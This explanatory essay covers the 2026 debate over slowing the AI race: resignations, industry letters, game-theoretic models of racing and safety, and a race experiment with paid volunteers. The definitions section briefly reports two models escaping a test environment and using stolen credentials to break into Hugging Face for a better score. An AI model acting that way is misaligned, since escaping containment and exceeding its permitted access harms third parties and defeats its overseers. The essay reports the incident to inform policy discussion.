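# Can the AI race be slowed, and how worried should people be?

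## What the debate is about and how it arose

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between countries, to build more capable artificial intelligence first. Each competitor fears falling behind. Many people who build the technology say that no competitor can drop out on its own, and some also say the race could end in human extinction. Some critics reply that the race is worth winning, others that the fear of extinction is overblown, and others that AI already does enough damage to worry about.

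The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and of caring more about beating each other than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, voiced agreement (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*), but neither endorsed the whole of Amodei's plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race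 They Started*). President Trump dismissed the calls for guardrails as a "SICK conspiracy" that would only benefit China (The Week, *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*).

Sceptics often see such warnings as advertising. The entrepreneur Brian Roemmele, quoted in The Week, read Amodei's essay as a sales pitch ahead of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Coxon's conduct is harder to explain that way. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but a shareholder has little to gain by calling the company reckless.

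Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the situation as a trap in which everyone involved appears to believe in the danger, but nobody believes that stopping on their own would reduce it.

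### Four questions in one

Much of the commentary on that week treated four questions as if they were one:

- Is there a race?
- Does it make developers less careful?
- Could anyone slow it down?
- How bad would the result be if nobody does?

Coxon has no doubt that companies are racing, but he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the race rests partly on beliefs about rivals, some of which may be false.

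He was more cautious in his claims about carelessness than his post suggested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race will sooner or later cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He had seen those incentives up close, though his prediction about their effects needs other evidence to support it.

He was fairly hopeful that American labs could slow down. In the thread, as reproduced in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that recent "warning shots" had made agreements between American labs more feasible. He saw no such progress towards preventing a global race, and thought that preventing one might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

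On the outcome, Coxon mostly reported other people's views, saying that those building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's figure is different because it is one man's estimate, gives a probability rather than a possibility, and covers a period that runs into 2036.

Others combine the answers differently. Zeev Farbman, who runs the Israeli AI company Lightricks, told Krieger in *AI – how worried should we really be?* that fears of AI destroying humanity are "hysteria", and that nobody will manage to slow AI development because the work would go on in China, Russia and the Middle East. The two claims are independent, since a race that nobody can stop might still end badly. The second claim is also disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* contains an estimate that Chinese labs trail American ones by six or seven months, and would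 trail by 13 or 14 if they had no American models and methods to follow. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. A reader could accept that estimate and still see no need for a slowdown.

### What the words mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model at the centre of the first public letter on pausing, was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

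Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Misalignment, the failure to do so, may stay hidden until a system has more autonomy or ability, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Her example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models broke out of a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, with the help of stolen credentials. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they apparently did it to get a better score.

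Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers worry most about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Whether this has begun depends on how strictly one defines it. Nolan applies the term to systems that take over "meaningful parts" of designing and training the next generation. In that sense it is under way, since Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the strict sense it has not happened. Amodei wrote only that it was starting, and Outlook India adds that the process is not yet fully autonomous.

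Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Coxon and Hubinger talked about people dying, but a future in which everyone survives and human decisions no longer matter would also count.

Everyday harms are those that AI already causes, or could soon cause, to particular people, such as lost jobs, fraud, fake images and harm to children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that concern about jobs and electricity bills, which many people blame on data centres, had made AI a central issue in the November 2026 midterm elections.

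Four verbs for restraint, "stop", "pause", "slow" and "pace", cause more confusion than any of these nouns. Stopping means ending development for good. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a partial version when he promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Pausing means halting for a set time or until a condition is met. The signatories of a famous letter requested a six-month pause in 2023. Slowing only reduces the speed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted this when he wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter of that July, that "going slower" would give the world time it badly needs. Pacing ties the speed to progress in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for capabilities to advance at a rate that lets risk prevention keep up.

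These demands can conflict. In a second essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but continued to argue for pacing. ChinaTalk points out that holding a finished model back for longer before its release does not count as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

News reports often miss the distinctions. Gold reported for CNN that the signatories of the employees' letter urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked it to help create the means of doing so later. Campaigners are partly to blame. The AI sceptic Ed Zitron, quoted in The Week, complained that nobody had given a substantive explanation of what "slowdown" means.

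### The public appeals, 2023 to 2026

The first of the big letters appeared in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July. Researchers who had been criticising the industry for years, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

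Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who had laid the foundations of the technology. The three executives risked little by signing, because the statement contained no request to any company, and their companies continued to build AI. That November the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. It is hard to tell how much the statement contributed to that.

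In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on what it called a bipartisan coalition. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The company heads who had signed in May 2023 did not sign this one. No government imposed the prohibition. Sanders promised his bill the following September, after Coxon's resignation.

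*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026, came from people inside the AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the version that the programmer Simon Willison quoted lists 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. It helped that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only a week earlier.

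The signatories argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, they said, but competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They added that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

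About 4 percent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, according to an estimate by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz cites in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Trask divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Those shares are low for what Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, described to Nolan as a "strong consensus". But the employee totals include all sorts of staff, and not signing doesn't mean disagreeing. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, so the letter is better evidence of their views than of the whole workforce's.

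The letter's wording helped attract signatories. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says openly that its vagueness about the danger was deliberate and let people with quite different fears sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, thought the vagueness was not worth the extra signatures. He argued that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean that summer's security breaches, while some signatories had human extinction in mind.

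OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios, OpenAI helped shape its language, and Altman said he had raised with White House officials the need to pace AI. Coxon resigned six weeks later.

### The main positions

People who want to race and win believe that somebody will gain military and economic power from AI. The entrepreneur Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech told Krieger that a Western slowdown would hand leadership to authoritarian states that face no comparable restraints, and that technological superiority is the free world's insurance policy.

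The July signatories and Amodei want a coordinated slowdown. They believe that most competitors would accept a slower pace if the others did too, and that a way to verify such an agreement must be in place before an emergency occurs.

Soares represents those who want to stop the AI race. He says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed like that about the chance of a bridge collapsing would close it at once. He argues that no security measure will contain a system that keeps making itself smarter, and that the only safe course is therefore not to build one.

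Others think the danger is overstated. In November 2026, Thompson and his co-author set out both sides of several AI debates, including the view that AI is a "normal but transformational technology" like electricity or cars. They also cite tests from that July and September in which AI agents could not tell when they had adequately solved a research problem, which is evidence against the expectation that such systems will redesign themselves next year.

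People who put existing harms first argue that talk of extinction draws attention and lawmaking away from those whom AI is hurting now. Gebru and Bender made this complaint in 2023. Chebaro, a columnist for Arab News, takes the threat to human existence seriously, but he found that ordinary people worry first about their jobs and then about what unregulated technology companies are doing to their children.

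## What formal models say about racing and safety

The employees who signed the July letter said competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how that could be true even if every company would prefer to be careful. But game theory cannot settle whether it is true of real companies, because a model's results follow from the payoffs its designer assumed, and modellers disagree about those.

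### Two labs and two speeds

This example uses invented numbers. Two labs each choose to be Careful or Fast. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both labs make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise, the Fast lab always wins. Going Fast creates a risk of disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each lab loses 100. The table shows each lab's average result under three assumptions about that risk.

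| Choices | 10% risk if anyone is Fast | 40% risk if anyone is Fast | 40% risk with one Fast lab, 70% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One Fast, one Careful | Fast 80, Careful −10 | Fast 20, Careful −40 | Fast 20, Careful −40 |
| Both Fast | 35 each | −10 each | −55 each |

At a 10 percent risk, a lab that races alone wins the prize nine times out of ten and suffers the disaster once, for an average of 90 − 10 = 80. Its rival never wins but suffers the same disaster, so it averages −10. If its rival is Careful, a lab gets 80 by going Fast and 50 by being Careful. If its rival is Fast, it gets 35 by going Fast and −10 by being Careful. Fast is better either way, so both labs race and get 35 each, although they would get 50 each if both were Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to be Careful would help both labs, but each would gain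 by breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it.

At 40 percent, racing alone is worth only 20, less than the 50 from shared caution, so a lab that trusts its rival to be Careful has no reason to race. But a lab that expects its rival to race should race too, since −10 is better than −40. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will do the same. Mistrust alone can keep both labs racing, so they most need a way to check on each other.

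In the last column, a second Fast lab adds to the danger. A lab with a Fast rival then does worse by joining the race (−55) than by staying out (−40), and Careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

With these prizes, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game at a risk of 25 percent. If each lab lost 1,000 in a disaster instead of 100, it would do so at a risk below 5 percent. The labs also need less trust in each other as the risk rises. At a 30 percent risk, caution is the better bet only for a lab that is about 78 percent sure its rival will be cautious. At 40 percent, the lab only has to think this more likely than not. Coxon's remark about "excessive paranoia" matters because, in an assurance game, an exaggerated fear of a rival is enough to start a race that neither side wants.

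### Does AI fit the prisoner's dilemma?

People who think the race can't be stopped usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as an example. In 2024 he dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful, because a country that fell months behind might stay behind for good and either side could break out of the treaty too easily. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models the contest between the United States and China for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play only once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic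 growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Playing only once matters a great deal, because neither country can later reward restraint or punish a breach.

Others dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing implies a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they argue that the same assumptions make the race a threat to survival, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They call the result a trust dilemma, which corresponds to the assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert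 and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The forum post makes the dispute more precise by tying it to p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In its version of the game, nothing happens if both sides hold back. A side that thinks extinction is nine times as bad as victory is good should then prefer a joint halt once it puts the risk above 10 percent. Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more. A commenter objected that an individual leader might value winning much more highly, because superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If so, the risk would have to be higher before that leader preferred restraint.

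Some company heads describe preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make as long as nobody expects every competitor to pause, so they are weak evidence of what either man would do.

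Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, had made the broader argument in TIME in 2023. She wrote that one side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing move. She listed other factors that could change the game, including how much safer it is to go slower, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob.

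Grace also pointed out that a company's payoffs differ from everyone else's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the companies' researchers and investors care a lot. In the two-lab example, a member of the public who shares in the prize no matter which lab wins would want both labs to be Careful at any level of risk.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that the fact that companies and countries are racing does not mean they have good reason to. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The other cities' haste does not make it wise to bring in a horse. She worries that calling something a race excuses those who impose risks on others and discourages attempts to persuade competitors to slow down.

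The better reply is that people who think the risk is low see different payoffs. Suppose one of the two labs puts the risk at 10 percent and the other at 40 percent. The optimistic lab goes Fast whatever its rival does. If the worried lab expects this, it goes Fast too, because its payoff is then −10 rather than −40. One optimistic lab is enough to start the race, even if the worried lab is right about the danger. Grace's argument still holds as a claim about what would be wise, but it does not predict what competitors with different beliefs will do.

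*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that players may race however large the catastrophe is. In standard investment theory, waiting becomes more valuable as the harm from a mistake grows, so a terrible enough outcome should make everyone hesitate. The paper argues that this reasoning fails when the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares the catastrophe. The 40 percent column shows part of the logic. A lab whose rival is Fast faces the same chance of disaster whether it races or not. Making the disaster twice as bad therefore lowers both of the lab's payoffs by the same amount, and the payoff from racing stays 30 higher.

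That reasoning fails if a second racer adds enough danger, as in the last column. It is also weaker before anybody has started, because a worse disaster makes a joint halt more attractive. Much of the disagreement between Grace and her opponents therefore depends on how much extra danger each additional racer creates, which is an assumption in the models rather than a measurement.

### How much safety competitors give up

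A choice between two speeds leaves out most of what companies decide. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to sacrifice, and modellers still build on it.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* minus *s*, so any caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

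A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and it gains more from this the more it dislikes losing. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, but with *n* evenly matched teams it wins only one time in *n*. Where the gain and the cost balance, the safety level is *µ*/(*en*), which gives:

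disaster risk = 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

This holds while *µ* is smaller than *en*. Beyond that point every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

More teams raise the risk, because each is less likely to cause the disaster through its own recklessness. More enmity also raises the risk, while a high *µ* lowers it, since capability then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. The percentages below come from applying the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 1.

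| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks. When capability matters a lot, a weak team is less likely to win if there are more teams. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for instance, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

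These percentages are not forecasts. They depend on the assumption that safety work always slows a team down, which rules out research that makes an AI system both safer and more useful. They also depend heavily on enmity. A team at *e* = 1 has nothing to lose by risking a catastrophe if it would otherwise lose the race, because it thinks a competitor's success is just as bad. Some wartime enemies may think this way, but if the catastrophe is human extinction, it is hard to believe that two companies in San Francisco would.

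*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It too finds that more firms make the race more dangerous. When the same total resources are spread over more competitors, each puts a larger share into speed.

Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so the firm might as well take part and hope to win. Likewise, in the two-lab example at a 40 percent risk, a lab accepts −10 because dropping out alone would leave it with −40. This could help explain why some company heads warn of catastrophe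 while investing billions in the technology that might cause it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the causes of such haste into impatience, the part of the danger that falls on others, and competition for the prize. A treaty between rivals could help with the last two, but not much with impatience.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage leads to premature releases, particularly when firms' technologies are similar. But competition can also make a firm wait, so that it can let its rivals experiment and learn from the results. Whether a firm hurries or waits depends on how long the first-mover advantage lasts compared with how much the firm can learn by watching.

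### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous in their model. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. When every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races, because the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. So a winner with a rival right behind it takes almost no precautions.

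Whether the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less risk when teams know everyone's capability. But if *µ* is 3 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams run a 15 percent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 30 percent risk when each knows both.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies the same question for states competing over a dangerous military technology. In its model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead brings a large chance of victory. Armstrong's model is as decisive as possible because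 any lead guarantees victory, which may be one reason information looks so harmful there.

Fudenberg and Koh instead studied information about whether a rival has stopped. In their model, two firms advance their technology at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The chance of a disaster that ends all profits depends only on the more advanced firm. A firm that treats its rival's technology as fixed compares the percentage rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the rate at which disaster arrives. If progress adds 30 percent a year to profits, the firm continues when the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year but stops when it is 40 percent.

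If both firms see each other's decisions at once, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. If the delay in learning that a rival has stopped is too long, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster becomes certain. If the delay is short, both firms stop, but each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped first, so the technology advances somewhat too far.

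Whether firms stop racing also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. They assume a level of danger at which each firm would rather stop from the beginning if the other did too. With little trust, the firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms rarely race forever. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival, and only very fast detection reliably undoes this harm.

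These models are more consistent with one another than they seem. Knowing how strong a rival is can push a close competitor to race harder, but it is safer for a company to stop if it knows its rival has stopped. A verification scheme that showed whether companies were keeping to an agreement, but revealed little about how capable their unreleased models were, would provide the benefit without most of the danger. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises further work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

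The results in *Racing to Ruin* also depend on the assumption that the danger never falls. In the model, firms can stop, but they cannot make the next step safer or start again after stopping. The model therefore fits the question of whether to stop AI development better than it fits Amodei's proposal to pace it, which relies on safety research catching up.

### States that lead and states that trail

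The models discussed so far mostly treat competitors as equals, but in practice some trail others, as Chinese labs trail American ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a lagging state would deploy a risky technology before anyone knew how to reduce its risks. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is capable, it uses the technology even while behind. A leader that treats a capable rival as a mortal enemy may therefore help cause the reckless behaviour it fears.

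*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could avoid this. The laggard agrees to stay out of one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. But when technological dominance brings high rewards, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large, presumably because a laggard close behind has too much to give up and one far behind has too little to offer. The gap changes quickly in AI, so the opportunity may not last long.

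### When regulation helps and when it hurts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. Developers need a fixed number of steps to reach AI supremacy in some field. They earn a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers give up nothing and move at a higher speed, *s*, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

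Suppose first that the final prize is close. If all developers cut corners, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but sometimes lose it to a disaster. As a group, they do better with safety when the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But each developer's payoff also depends on what its rival does. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Safety therefore spreads by imitation only if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*).

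If unsafe developers are 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety on their own, so regulation changes nothing. Between 33 and 78 percent, they act unsafely even though they would all be better off acting safely, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, taking risks is better for both the individual developer and the group, so regulation only delays the benefits. Including developers who start out safe and then copy their rivals' behaviour does not change these thresholds.

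When the prize is far off, the small benefits along the way matter more than winning it, and developers tend to act safely without any rules. Where the risk is low, they can be more careful than is best for the group, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should then encourage risk-taking.

The paper measures welfare by the developers' average gains, and the worst a disaster can do in the basic model is wipe out those gains. It would therefore be a serious mistake to conclude that society should tolerate a 30 percent chance of extinction. The authors report that the results also hold when a setback spreads to other participants in the race, but this does not account for people outside the race who could lose their jobs or their lives. The model is more convincing for products whose failure might be expensive.

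Later work from the same research group looked for rules that avoid the harm. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), a summary of that work, reports that punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it where it is harmful but also suppresses useful risk-taking. Punishing only those who voluntarily promised to be safe and then broke that promise avoids most of this side effect. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found that unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer when a few developers have many more connections than the rest, because others imitate them. A regulator could then concentrate on those few. However, the simulations involved at least a hundred developers, while only a handful of companies build frontier models.

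Sharing the prize could also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing the race then hurts less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. For two firms at full enmity that know each other's capabilities, with *µ* = 1, the risk of disaster in the model falls from 67 to 49 percent if both pledge half of their winnings and value a donated dollar at 60 percent of a dollar kept. However, a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

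Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that limits on computing power, which many proposals rely on, can make AI less safe. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make AI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. They also found that a public AI project that puts safety first can help, as can credible commitments by individual firms. If one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down somewhat too, whereas in the two-lab prisoner's dilemma the rival would take the prize. Rivals respond this way because firms in their model can adjust their speed by degrees and face less pressure when a competitor slows down. If real companies behave this way, a company that slows down alone achieves more than the usual argument about the race suggests.

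The same model could explain why companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies need not be acting out of public-minded restraint when they do so, because common rules relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Amodei's appeal in September fits that explanation, but he could have made the same appeal simply because he fears what his company is building.

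## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

The players in the previous section's models calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well, but real people may do neither. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play such a race and recorded their choices. Han also worked on the evolutionary models of regulation described above. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, helped fund the experiment through a grant to Han.

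### A race for £2

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and 340 of them finished. Software paired each person with an anonymous stranger, and each played a company racing for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

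Choosing Unsafe sped a player up but raised the risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. That risk equalled a fixed cap multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Under a 60 percent cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Different groups played with caps of 10, 60 and 90 percent. A loser ran no risk of a setback and kept the small payments from each round.

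The table shows the average points earned by players who never change their choice in a nine-round race, which is the average length under these rules.

| Cap on the risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | Unsafe 109, Safe 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | Unsafe 49, Safe 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | Unsafe 12, Safe 5 |

Under the 10 percent cap, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is hardly a dilemma. Under the other two caps, the table describes an assurance game. But players who can change their minds can also play Unsafe just once. Against a rival who is always Safe, that gives a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe move carries a setback risk of only 10 percent, even under the highest cap.

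Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to help predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under either cap, and their attitudes to risk did not help predict how often they did so.

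The researchers added the 10 percent cap later because the first results did not match their model. Unsafe play was higher in the group with this cap, at 64 percent (one caption in the paper reverses the comparison). But 69 percent of the people in that group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players.

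The stakes were too small for these results to show that people ignore danger. For a winner who had played Unsafe half the time, raising the cap from 60 to 90 percent increased the expected loss on the £2 prize by 30p. People might overlook 30p and still notice a risk to their company or their life.

### What the players responded to

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the same data for other patterns, analysing 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. Such a search can suggest hypotheses but is a poor way to confirm them, and they label the results exploratory.

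The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. After a rival had just played Unsafe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as after Safe (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640, depending on whether the regression included the player's own first move). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. These figures apply to players who had just played Safe and were in an average position in the race.

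The statistical model that the researchers registered in advance gives weaker support. It allows each pair of players to have its own general level of Unsafe play, and it estimates that a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds of an Unsafe response by a factor of only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs who had settled into Unsafe play together, rather than players responding to each other's moves.

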